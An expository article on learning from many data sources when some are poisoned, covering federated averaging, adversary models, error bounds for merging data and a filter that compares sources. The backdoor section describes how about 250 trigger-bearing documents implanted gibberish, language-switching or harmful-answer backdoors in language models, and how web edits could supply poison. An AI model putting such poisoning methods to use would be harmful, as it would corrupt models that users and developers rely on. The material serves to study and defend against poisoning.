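# Learning from many data sources when some are poisoned: merging the data or aggregating by source

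## Sources, clients and the ways to combine them

Multi-source learning means training one model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, laboratories, phone users or paid annotators. In federated learning, the sources are usually called clients, and they keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Some sources may be careless or malicious. The learner can merge all the data and discard the record of who sent what, or it can keep that record and use it to limit the harm a bad source does.

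In a typical case from Brazil, *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) trained classifiers on the records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals. The models used 22 routine measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood counts, to predict whether a patient would die. The smallest hospital had 86 patients, too few to train a good neural network alone. A network trained jointly across the hospitals beat that hospital's own network by 0.35 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. At another hospital, the joint network did worse than the local one by 0.09. The study assumed, as is common in this field, that all the hospitals and the server were honest. Without that assumption, how the server combines the 21 contributions affects security as well as accuracy.

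### Risk, excess risk and learnability

Let x stand for a patient's measurements, y for the outcome, and D for the unknown distribution that produces such pairs. The learner picks a model h from an allowed class H, for instance all linear classifiers or all neural networks of one fixed shape. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a new case:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

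If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of an error on the next patient. The excess risk is the gap between the learned model and the best model in the class:

R(h) − min R(h′), with the minimum over all h′ in H.

Suppose the best linear classifier misclassifies 15% of patients. A learner that returns a linear classifier that misclassifies 17% has an excess risk of 0.02, and only those two percentage points of error are due to the learner.

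Nobody can compute R(h) directly, because D is unknown. With m samples in hand, the learner can compute the average loss on them, the empirical risk:

R̂(h) = (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(h(xⱼ), yⱼ).

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns the model in H with the lowest R̂(h).

Whether any learner can succeed with a given class is the subject of PAC learnability, short for "probably approximately correct". A class H is PAC learnable if there are a learner L and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, a set S of at least m(ε, δ) independent samples from D gives

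R(L(S)) ≤ min R(h) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance ε is the "approximately" and δ is the allowance for an unlucky sample.

A related property, uniform convergence, explains why ERM works. It holds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ s(m, δ), with the supremum over all h in H,

where the bound s shrinks to zero as m grows. The bound has to cover all models at once because ERM chooses its model after looking at the data, so a guarantee for one model fixed in advance would not apply to the choice. The rest is a short chain. Write ĥ for the model that ERM returns and h₀ for the best model in the class. Then

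R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + s ≤ R̂(h₀) + s ≤ R(h₀) + 2s.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk. The excess risk is therefore at most 2s. In many common settings s falls roughly as 1/√m, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound.

If N sources each draw m samples honestly from the same D, the merged data are Nm honest samples and the bound falls as 1/√(Nm). In the lecture slides *Robust Learning from Multiple Sources*, Lampert describes merging all datasets and minimizing the training error as a strategy that has a guarantee if all the sources are sound. The chain above gives no such guarantee once some samples do not come from D.

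### One round of federated averaging

Hospitals often cannot share their data, and phone users may not want to. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed leaving the data where they are and introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), which proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model parameters θₜ to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients starts from θₜ, runs gradient descent on its own data, usually in small batches and for one or more passes, and sends back the resulting parameters. The server averages these parameters, weighting each client by its number of samples, to get θₜ₊₁. In the Brazilian study, all 21 hospitals took part in every round, and performance levelled off after about five rounds.

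Federated averaging looks like a way of keeping sources apart, but in its simplest form it is a way of merging them. Let client i hold mᵢ samples out of a total of M, let wᵢ = mᵢ/M be its weight, and let Fᵢ(θ) be the average loss of the model θ on its data. The average loss on the merged data is

F(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(θ), and therefore ∇F(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ∇Fᵢ(θ).

Suppose that every client takes part and takes a single step, with learning rate η, on its full dataset:

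θᵢ = θₜ − η∇Fᵢ(θₜ).

The weights sum to one, so the server's average is

Σᵢ wᵢθᵢ = θₜ − η Σᵢ wᵢ∇Fᵢ(θₜ) = θₜ − η∇F(θₜ).

This is exactly the step that a single computer would take using all the records, provided that each hospital is weighted by its share of the patients. A hospital with 86 of 17,022 patients has a weight of about 0.005. If the server gave all 21 hospitals the same weight, its weight would be 0.048, and the result would be a gradient step on a dataset in which each of its patients appeared more than nine times.

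Plain averaging also discards the source of each contribution, as merging does. McMahan and colleagues point out that aggregation does not require the source of an update, so clients could send their updates through an anonymizing network such as Tor. This helps privacy, but it also means that plain averaging treats a poisoned update the same way as an honest one, just as merging does with poisoned records.

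The equality is exact only for a single full-batch step. In practice, clients take many steps per round because communication is slow compared with local computation. Doing this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in experiments by McMahan and colleagues. But from the second step on, each client computes its gradient at its own updated parameters, while gradient descent on the merged data would compute all the gradients at the same parameters.

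A small example shows the effect. Clients A and B have equally many samples, and the model has one parameter, θ. A's loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0. B's loss is 3(θ − 4)²/2, which is lowest at 4 and has three times the curvature. The merged loss is lowest at 3, closer to B's optimum because B's loss rises faster. Averaging the clients' models also settles at 3 with one local step per round, but at about 2.39 with ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With very many local steps it settles at 2, halfway between the clients' optima, because each client reaches its own optimum before averaging and the curvature of its loss no longer affects the result.

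Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift and prove that it slows federated averaging even if every client takes part in every round with its full dataset. Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, showed that for quadratic losses, such as those of A and B, local steps amount to gradient descent on a surrogate loss. They also showed that the clients' learning rate controls how far the surrogate's minimum lies from the true one. Drift grows with the number of local steps and with heterogeneity, the differences between honest sources (*Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning*, 2026).

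In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025) trained a network on brain scans across three sites and found that extra local passes per round sharply degraded it. They suspect that differences between the sites caused this, and they kept to one pass per round for 50 rounds.

Averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate small samples. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but had a lower loss on the full training set than either network when they started from the same parameters. Federated averaging restarts all its clients from a shared θₜ in every round, which helps explain why it works as well as it does. It is often a good approximation to merging the data. For example, *Federated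 Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports that, on data from 22,234 patients at six HIV treatment sites, federated models approached the performance of models trained on the centralized data in all four prediction tasks, though the gains varied considerably from site to site.

### Three strategies

Merge-then-learn combines all Nm samples into one dataset and trains on it. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as common practice. Merging wastes no data when every source is honest, but a fixed share of poisoned sources can prevent it from learning the best model, no matter how much data arrives. Plain federated averaging also falls into this category, apart from the drift just described.

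Filter-then-merge uses source identity to choose which datasets to trust, then discards it before training. In the version that Lampert outlines, the learner measures a distance between every pair of datasets and trusts a source if its dataset is close to at least half of the others. It then merges the trusted datasets and runs ERM on them, as in merge-then-learn, with no record of which source supplied which data. A softer version keeps every source but multiplies its loss by a weight wᵢ, so that suspicious sources count for less.

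A server can also combine updates or whole models without merging the data. In federated learning, it can replace the mean of the updates with a robust aggregation rule such as the median, which a minority of clients cannot move arbitrarily far. Alternatively, each source can train a complete model, and the server can combine the models' predictions. Wichmann and colleagues tried something close to this with random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Their server set a total of 550 trees, assigned each hospital a quota in proportion to its number of patients, and pooled the returned trees into one forest. Separate training does not by itself defend against poisoning. In this case, for example, the server used source identity only to set the quotas, and it shuffled the trees together without checking whether one hospital's trees disagreed with all the rest.

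Filtering and robust aggregation both require the server to see each contribution separately. If the clients encrypt their updates so that the server sees only the sum, it can still compute the average but cannot compare individual updates.

### Which sources the adversary controls

Konstantinov and colleagues define an adversary as a function that takes all N original datasets and returns N datasets, some of them altered. The learner sees only the returned datasets and does not know which sources are genuine. The adversary may know the data, the distribution D and the learning algorithm, but it must leave k sources unchanged, so the poisoned fraction is α = (N − k)/N.

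A fixed-set adversary controls sources chosen before the data are drawn. An example is a group of hackers who have broken into four of the 21 hospitals (α ≈ 0.19) and can't switch to others whose data would be more useful to them. A flexible-set adversary reads all 21 datasets before deciding which four to corrupt. It is strictly stronger because its choice of sources can bias the data that remain. For example, it could replace the records of the four hospitals with the highest death rates. The other 17 datasets would be genuine but would make the disease look milder than it is.

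With the adversary in place, Konstantinov and colleagues extend PAC learnability to many sources. Write S′ for the original datasets and A(S′) for what the adversary returns. A class H is multi-source PAC learnable if one learner L achieves

R(L(A(S′))) ≤ min R(h) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, against every adversary of the given type with α below one half, once each source holds at least m(ε, δ) samples. The adversary may tailor its attack to L, while L has to work without knowing α. The definition requires success as m grows, that is, with more samples per source, and N can stay constant. Having more sources is a different resource, and it need not have the same effect.

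### What a controlled source can send

In a federated system, a second limit on the adversary is what a client under its control can send. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training data, for example by flipping labels or perturbing inputs, but otherwise follows the protocol. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) includes clients that use poisoned data passively, perhaps without knowing it, as well as those that act on purpose. A Byzantine client, by contrast, may send any update.

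*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) observes that data poisoning is a special case of Byzantine behavior, since a Byzantine client can always send the update that a poisoned dataset would have produced. But a Byzantine client can also send updates that no poisoned dataset could produce. For example, if the hospitals train a logistic regression, scale all measurements to a fixed range and send gradients, then the length of a gradient is bounded, whatever labels or patients a hospital invents within that range. A Byzantine hospital can send a vector a million times longer than that bound.

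The adversary in Konstantinov and colleagues' work is a data poisoner because it acts on datasets, but it has more freedom than most because it can write any records. Work on Byzantine clients usually assumes that the set of Byzantine clients is fixed but unknown.

Hindawi and colleagues used access control, admitting only sites that held a secret token, partly to limit poisoning. This excludes unauthorized sites, but a hospital with a valid token can still contribute corrupted records.

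### What the attack is for

Attackers also differ in their aims. Untargeted attackers try to make the model worse in general, for instance by flipping the recorded outcomes of many patients. Targeted attackers try to cause a particular error on what *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) calls a specified collection of inputs. That collection can be a single input. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) discusses an attack in which one malicious client tries to make the model misclassify one chosen input with high confidence, while the model otherwise converges as usual. A backdoor is a targeted error tied to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any input. For example, the mortality model might behave normally except that it predicts survival for any record containing one exact, medically meaningless platelet count.

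Papers use the word "Byzantine" differently. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats Byzantine attacks as the worst case of untargeted attacks, while *Mitigating Sybil Attacks* uses the word for any attack with arbitrary updates and then divides such attacks by aim. Separating an attacker's aim from its means is clearer, because a Byzantine client can pursue any of these aims, and so can a client that only poisons its data.

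The aim also determines how useful a bound on excess risk is, because risk is an average over D. A model with an excess risk of only 0.01 may still be wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 1% of the population, if the best model gets that group right. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary data adds nothing to the risk.

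## What merging all the data can and cannot guarantee

Merge-then-learn has its guarantee only on the assumption that every record comes from D. Konstantinov and colleagues worked out what a fixed-set adversary can do to a learner that merges once this assumption fails. Their theorem requires only that the class H is non-trivial, which means that it contains two models, h₁ and h₂, that agree on some input x₁ and disagree on another input x₂. Linear classifiers and neural networks meet this condition easily. Take any such class, any N and m, and any learner that merges the data before training. Then there are a distribution D, on which the best model in H makes no errors at all, and a fixed-set adversary A such that

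P( R(L(A(S′))) > α/(8(1 − α)) ) > 1/20.

This floor depends only on α. Adding sources or taking more samples from each one does not lower it if the poisoned fraction stays the same. A learner that merges the data therefore cannot satisfy the definition of multi-source PAC learnability.

The theorem covers ERM and also learners that merge the data and then train with a robust procedure, such as one that discards outliers or ignores the records with the highest losses.

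### A common point and a rare point

The proof uses a distribution with only two inputs. The rare point x₂ has probability α/(2(1 − α)), and the common point x₁ has the rest. The true labels follow one of two models, h₁ or h₂. Both give x₁ the same label, so the learner only has to determine the label of x₂.

The k honest sources hold (1 − α)Nm samples, so C, the number of times x₂ appears among them, averages αNm/2. The adversary controls αNm records, twice that average, and by a standard tail bound, C is at most αNm with probability above 3/20. In that case, the adversary writes C copies of x₂ with the wrong label into its own datasets and fills the rest with correctly labelled copies of x₁.

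The merged data now contain x₂ exactly C times with each label. If the true labels had followed the other model, the adversary would have produced the same merged dataset. The learner therefore returns the same model in both cases, and that model is wrong about x₂ in one of them. Its errors on x₂ in the two cases sum to the probability of x₂, so in at least one case the average error is at least half that probability. In that case, the error never exceeds the probability of x₂, so at least a third of the time it is at least a quarter of that probability, which is α/(8(1 − α)). Multiplying 1/3 by 3/20 gives the 1/20 in the theorem.

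Suppose that 20 hospitals hold 1,000 records each and the adversary controls four of them, so that α = 0.2. The rare point then has probability 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. It could be a pattern of blood values found in one patient in eight. About 2,000 of the 16,000 honest records show the pattern, and the adversary adds about 2,000 copies with the opposite outcome. The adversary has room for 4,000 records, which is practically always enough because the honest count has a standard deviation of about 42. The merged data then contain about 4,000 patients with the pattern, half of whom died, and nobody can tell from these data whether the honest hospitals reported the deaths or the survivals. The theorem's floor is 0.2/6.4, or about 3.1%.

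The real damage in this example is larger than the theorem's floor, because the theorem's constants are conservative. A classifier with a fixed prediction for each input has an error of 0 if it is right about x₂ and 12.5% if it is wrong. In the worse of the example's two cases, it is wrong at least about half the time. The adversary also leaves half of its budget unused. If x₂ had a probability just under 0.25, the honest sources would hold just under 4,000 copies, the adversary could still match nearly all of them, and the error would approach α/(1 − α) = 25%, which is eight times the floor.

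Collecting more data from each source does not change this. With a million samples per source, the honest hospitals would hold about two million records of the rare pattern, and the adversary could submit four million.

The attack works only because the learner has discarded the record of which source sent which data. In the proof, the adversary packs its wrong labels together, so about two of its four datasets would contain only mislabelled copies of x₂, and the other two would contain none. Each honest dataset would contain about 125 copies of x₂, all with the same label. An adversary could spread its copies more cleverly, but Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a filter that compares the sources with each other overcomes this limit as m grows.

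Learning from many sources is easier because the learner can use information about which records came from the same source. The limits on the adversary, which must corrupt whole datasets chosen in advance and can't pick individual records, are not enough to explain the advantage. By the theorem, the same restricted adversary defeats every learner that merges the data.

### An error in proportion to the poisoned fraction

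Merging with ERM still comes with a weaker guarantee, which takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Write R̂_G(h) for the average loss of a model on the honest records and B(h) for its average loss on the poisoned ones. ERM minimizes the average over both, so for the model ĥ that it returns and the best model h₀,

(1 − α)R̂_G(ĥ) + αB(ĥ) ≤ (1 − α)R̂_G(h₀) + αB(h₀).

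Whatever the adversary writes, B(h₀) − B(ĥ) is at most 1. Therefore

R̂_G(ĥ) ≤ R̂_G(h₀) + α/(1 − α).

Against a fixed-set adversary, the honest records are km independent samples from D, and uniform convergence on those records gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h₀) + α/(1 − α) + 2s(km, δ).

The last term shrinks to zero as the data grow, but the middle term does not. The middle term is 0.25 in the example with four poisoned sources out of 20. With one poisoned source out of 100, it is about 0.01, which many users could accept. The two-point example shows that a learner with fixed predictions cannot improve on the middle term in the worst case. Merging may do much better on more benign distributions. When honest sources differ, plain averaging can be close to optimal.

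This limit is much older than federated learning. Kearns and Li's 1993 paper *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* studied a single dataset in which each record is clean with probability 1 − α and otherwise supplied by an adversary, who can choose anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct model, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Under this malicious noise, no learner with fixed predictions can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), and ERM achieves this bound.

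Malicious noise closely resembles merged data from a fixed-set adversary. In both cases, which records are corrupted does not depend on their content, so the remaining records are still a fair sample from D. The number of corrupted records is random under malicious noise and exactly αNm with a fixed-set adversary, but this difference hardly matters in a large dataset.

The same limit determines how much poison a learner can tolerate. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, no non-trivial class of models is learnable to error ε once malicious noise reaches ε/(1 + ε), whatever the sample size. For an error of 5%, that is a noise rate of about 4.8%, so a group of 20 hospitals that merges its records cannot guarantee a 5% error if even one hospital is malicious. The paper also shows that the amount of data needed rises steeply near the limit. If the noise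 rate is Δ below it, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible combination.

A stronger adversary reads the whole dataset before it decides which records to corrupt. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced this model in 2002 as nasty noise, and showed that the best possible error with fixed predictions rises to 2α. ERM again achieves this error. Replacing a share α of the original Nm honest records shifts the average loss of any model by at most α. The adversary can therefore make a bad model look better by up to α and the best model look worse by up to α, for a total of 2α.

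When each source has one sample, a flexible-set adversary has the same freedom, since it corrupts a source by corrupting one record of its choice. Its advantage over the fixed-set adversary shrinks as the number of samples per source grows. If all patients are drawn from the same D, death rates vary widely by chance among hospitals with 20 patients each but barely differ among hospitals with a million each, so the adversary gains little by choosing which of the larger hospitals to corrupt. If N stays fixed and m grows, the data from every possible set of k honest sources comes to resemble D, so the guarantee for merging with ERM approaches the α/(1 − α) of the fixed-set case.

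These limits ignore computing time. ERM may have to search the entire class for the model that agrees with the most records, which is often infeasible. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked whether the adversary's choice of records matters more for algorithms that run in polynomial time. They found that it largely doesn't if the algorithm has to work for every distribution, because an efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient one with error of about τ(1 − α) + α under nasty noise. For τ = α/(1 − α), this gives 2α. The choice can matter more if the algorithm has to work for only one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any constant r, there are classes for which efficient algorithms tolerate r times as much malicious noise as nasty noise.

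Their construction for a known distribution uses contradictions in the data. When the same input appears with both labels, the learner knows that the adversary wrote at least one of the two records, which reveals something about the adversary's behaviour. Many natural algorithms instead ignore contradictory pairs, and for these Blanc and colleagues prove that nasty noise is at most about twice as harmful as malicious noise. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate α, it can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at just under α/2. Neither approach helps in the two-point example, where the merged records of x₂ consist entirely of contradictory pairs. An algorithm that ignores these pairs has no data on x₂, and one that studies them finds both labels equally often.

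### Halving the error with randomized predictions

In the two-point example, a learner that must commit to one label for x₂ may be wrong every time x₂ comes up. A learner that flips a coin each time instead is wrong in half of these cases, whichever label is true. Since x₂ has a probability of 12.5%, the coin-flipping learner's error is 6.25%. This is still twice the theorem's lower bound, so randomization does not bring the error below it.

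*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that the same reduction is possible in general. With randomized predictions, the best achievable error under malicious noise is ½ · α/(1 − α), half the old limit. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no learner could do better, but with a reasonable amount of data their own method only reduced the error to 6/7 of the old limit.

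Blanc's algorithm works without identifying the honest records. It treats each model c in the class as a possible truth, in which case the honest records are among those that agree with c. The goal is a single predictor whose error would be low enough in all of these cases. A minimax argument shows that such a predictor exists. To find it with an additional error of ε, the algorithm runs ERM on the order of 1/ε times and uses on the order of d/ε² samples. The result is a randomized mixture of majority votes, each taken over at most seven models from H. The votes are necessary because, as Blanc shows, a mixture of single models from H cannot always reach the optimal error.

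The same algorithm has an error of 3α/2 under nasty noise, which is the best possible if the learner does not know the distribution of inputs. If the learner knows the distribution, a different algorithm achieves an error of α.

| Noise in the merged data | Best error, fixed predictions | Best error, randomized predictions | At α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (like a fixed-set adversary) | α/(1 − α) | ½ · α/(1 − α) | 25% and 12.5% |
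| Nasty (like a flexible-set adversary with m = 1) | 2α | 3α/2 | 40% and 30% |
| Nasty, with a known input distribution | 2α | α | 40% and 20% |

All these figures are for the case where some model in the class makes no errors on honest data, and they omit terms that vanish as the amount of data grows.

A randomized medical prediction can be read as a probability. For patients with the disputed blood pattern, the model would give a 50% risk of death instead of a confident answer that may be wrong for all of them. Blanc also shows that the higher limit applies to learners with fixed predictions only because of heavy points, which are single inputs that carry a noticeable share of the probability and appear many times in the data. Without heavy points, a learner can round a randomized predictor to a fixed one with little added error. Patient records with 22 measurements rarely repeat exactly,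 so the higher limits may be too pessimistic for such data. In the worst case, though, the error still grows in proportion to α, and no amount of merged data brings it to zero.

### Losing track of sources when nobody lies

Even without an adversary, learning is slower when the learner doesn't know which source each data point came from. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) measures how much slower in a simple model. A learner wants to know whether a state of the world is 0 or 1, for instance whether a product is worth buying. It receives signals that are also 0 or 1, each from a source drawn at random from a known mix. A source-aware learner also sees the reliability of each signal's source, like someone who reads full reviews, while a source-blind learner sees only the signals, like someone who reads an aggregate rating.

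Their main result assumes that there is no fake data. Sources may be useless, but a signal of 1 never makes the state 1 less likely. Let x be the average probability that a signal is correct when the state is 0, and y the same probability when the state is 1. If the average signal is pure noise, then x + y = 1. If x + y = 1 + γ for some γ above zero, the source-blind learner can match the source-aware one in every decision problem, given enough signals. In large samples, the factor by which it needs more signals is at most

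2 log(1 − γ)/log(1 − γ²),

which is about 2/γ when γ is small. If the average signal is correct 75% of the time in both states, then γ = 0.5 and the factor is at most about 4.8. If it is correct 51% of the time, then γ = 0.02 and the factor is at most about 101. (A remark in the paper gives 8 and 200 for these two cases, which does not agree with its own formula.)

The factor is large when a few excellent sources are hidden among many useless ones. Suppose that 2% of sources always tell the truth and the other 98% toss a coin. The source-aware learner only has to wait for one truthful source. After 150 signals, the chance that it has seen none is below 5%, and in that case a guess is still right half the time, so the learner is right about 98% of the time overall. The source-blind learner sees signals that are correct 51% of the time and has to go by the majority, so it needs about 10,000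 signals to be right equally often. A learner with access to a lot of data can still reach this accuracy.

If some of the data may be fake, there may be no amount of extra data that makes up for merging it. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a mix in which half the sources always send correct signals and half always send incorrect ones. The source-aware learner can work out the answer from a single signal, because it can reverse any signal that comes from an incorrect source. The source-blind learner sees correct and incorrect signals equally often, so it never learns anything.

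The records of x₂ in the two-point example form the same kind of mix, with one wrong label for every right one. However, the source-aware learner in this model is given the reliability of each source, whereas a hospital network has only the name of the hospital each record came from and must work out which hospitals to trust. The comparison therefore shows the most that source information can be worth, and a learner given only the sources' names may gain less.

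### Backdoors in large training sets

The bounds above tie the damage to the poisoned fraction, which suggests that adding clean data should weaken an attack. Souly, Rando and their co-authors tested this for backdoors in language models. Developers first train such models on a very large body of merged text, much of it from the public web, in a phase called pretraining. Anyone who can publish or edit web pages may be able to contribute to that text.

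For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on about 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models.

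Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 indicated a successful attack.

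The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this did not noticeably weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

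Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other attacks. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and much less on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on data that paired harmful questions with harmful answers if the question contained a trigger, and with refusals if it did not. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, and the model behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

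A bound on average error barely captures this, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. The guarantee for merging with ERM does not strictly apply to these models, because language models train on an unbounded loss. If it did apply, a poisoned fraction of 0.00016% would add at most about 0.00016 percentage points to the error. The lower bound in the theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues is no more informative. It is about 0.00002% for this α, which would suggest that the poison is harmless.

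The two-point example helps to explain why clean data do not dilute a backdoor. In that example, the adversary had to match about 2,000 honest copies of the rare point, and it needed a fixed share of the data because the number of honest copies grew with the dataset. When an attacker invents a trigger, no honest documents contain it, so every document with the trigger is poisoned, whether the rest of the training set holds six billion tokens or 260 billion. The attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the association. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, because putting many poisoned examples in the same step made each of them less effective.

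Further training on clean text alone gradually weakened the German backdoor once it was in place, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. The experiments don't show whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that developers apply afterwards, or whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it is an extrapolation to say that the same number of poisoned examples would work on bigger ones.

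An attacker could probably place far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that someone who times Wikipedia edits well could control about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model.

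## Filtering sources by comparing them with each other

Honest datasets drawn from the same distribution become more similar as they grow. If records are grouped by source, a learner can therefore look for datasets that differ from the rest. Konstantinov and colleagues built a learner that filters out such datasets and merges the others. They proved that its excess risk falls to zero as m grows, provided that fewer than half of the sources are poisoned.

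### The discrepancy between two datasets

The filter needs a measure of how far apart two datasets are. Write R̂ᵢ(h) for the average loss of a model h on the dataset Sᵢ of source i. The discrepancy between two datasets is

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = sup |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)|, with the supremum over all h in H.

If two hospitals' datasets have a discrepancy of 0.02, every model in the class has error rates on the two datasets that differ by at most two percentage points.

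Lampert lists two properties the distance must have. Datasets from the same distribution must come closer together as they grow, and a dataset close to an honest one must be safe to train on. Many familiar distances lack one or the other. Total variation lacks the first because it compares how often each exact record occurs. Two honest hospitals almost never hold identical records of 22 measurements, so the total variation between their datasets stays near its maximum of 1 however many patients they have. A distance that compared only the patients' measurements would lack the second because it would miss flipped outcomes. Discrepancy has both properties. Honest datasets come closer together as they grow, by uniform convergence, and a small discrepancy by definition limits how much any model's average loss can change from one dataset to the other.

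### The four steps of the learner

The learner takes N datasets of m records each and a tolerated failure probability δ. It then does the following:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of datasets.
2. Trust a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources (N/2 of them, rounded down) is no more than 2s(m, δ/(2N)).
3. Merge the datasets of all the trusted sources.
4. Run ERM on the merged data and return the result.

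Here s is the uniform-convergence bound, with a failure probability of δ/(2N) for each source. The threshold is twice this bound because two honest datasets can have errors in opposite directions. With 20 hospitals, a hospital needs to be close to ten others. None of the steps uses α, so the learner doesn't need to know how many sources are poisoned.

### Why the filter works

The proof starts from two conditions on the honest data. On each honest dataset, the average loss of every model must lie within s(m, δ/(2N)) of its risk. On all k honest datasets combined, this average must lie within s(km, δ/2) of the risk. The chance that any of these conditions fails is at most k · δ/(2N) + δ/2, which is no more than δ.

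When the conditions hold, every honest source passes the filter. The empirical risks on any two honest datasets each lie within s(m, δ/(2N)) of the true risk, so the discrepancy between the datasets is at most the threshold. Since more than half of the sources are honest, each honest source has enough honest neighbours.

A poisoned source may pass too, but only if it is close to an honest one. It needs N/2 close neighbours, and there are fewer than N/2 other poisoned sources, so at least one of its neighbours must be honest. If four of 20 hospitals are poisoned, a poisoned hospital has only three accomplices, and at least seven of its ten neighbours must be honest. Let i be a poisoned source that passes and j an honest neighbour. With s short for s(m, δ/(2N)), every model h satisfies

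|R̂ᵢ(h) − R(h)| ≤ |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)| + |R̂ⱼ(h) − R(h)| ≤ 2s + s = 3s.

A poisoned dataset that gets through can therefore misstate the risk of a model by at most three times as much as an honest dataset might by bad luck. Poisoned sources make up at most a share α of the trusted ones, so the average loss on the merged data lies within s(km, δ/2) + 3α s(m, δ/(2N)) of the risk. As usual with ERM, the excess risk is at most twice this amount:

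R(ĥ) − min R(h) ≤ 2s(km, δ/2) + 6α s(m, δ/(2N)).

This is Theorem 1 of Konstantinov and colleagues for the fixed-set adversary. Both terms go to zero as m grows, even if N and α stay the same, so every class with uniform convergence is multi-source PAC learnable.

### The filter on the rare-point data

The two-point example in which merging fails also shows how the filter works. Each of the 20 hospitals holds 1,000 records, four hospitals are poisoned, and one patient in eight has the rare pattern. Suppose the adversary spreads its 2,000 mislabelled records evenly across the four poisoned hospitals. Each poisoned dataset then holds 500 copies of the rare point with the wrong outcome and 500 correctly labelled copies of the common point. The true model makes no errors on an honest dataset and is wrong on half the records in a poisoned one, so the discrepancy between the two datasets is 0.5.

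When the class contains only the models h₁ and h₂, the discrepancy between two honest datasets depends only on how many copies of the rare point each one holds. This count has a standard deviation of about 10 per hospital, so most discrepancies between honest hospitals are around 0.01, and the largest is usually below 0.05.

For a class of two models, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives s ≈ 0.064 at δ = 0.05, so the threshold is about 0.13. Each poisoned hospital's dataset is close to only the other three poisoned ones. The filter drops all four, and ERM on the remaining 16 datasets finds the true model. Coordination does not help the adversary here, because even four identical datasets have only three neighbours each.

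If the adversary puts its wrong labels into two datasets, as in the proof, those two have a discrepancy of 1 from every honest dataset. Its other two datasets contain only the common point and have a discrepancy of about 0.125 from the honest ones, almost exactly at the threshold. These two may or may not pass the filter, but they do no harm because all their labels are correct.

### Staying under the threshold

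An adversary who knows the threshold can poison few enough records in each dataset to pass the filter. In the example, a poisoned dataset passes if at most 12.7% of its records, or 127 out of 1,000, carry the wrong label. The attack still fails here because four such datasets contribute only 508 wrong copies of the rare point, while the honest data contains 2,000 correct copies.

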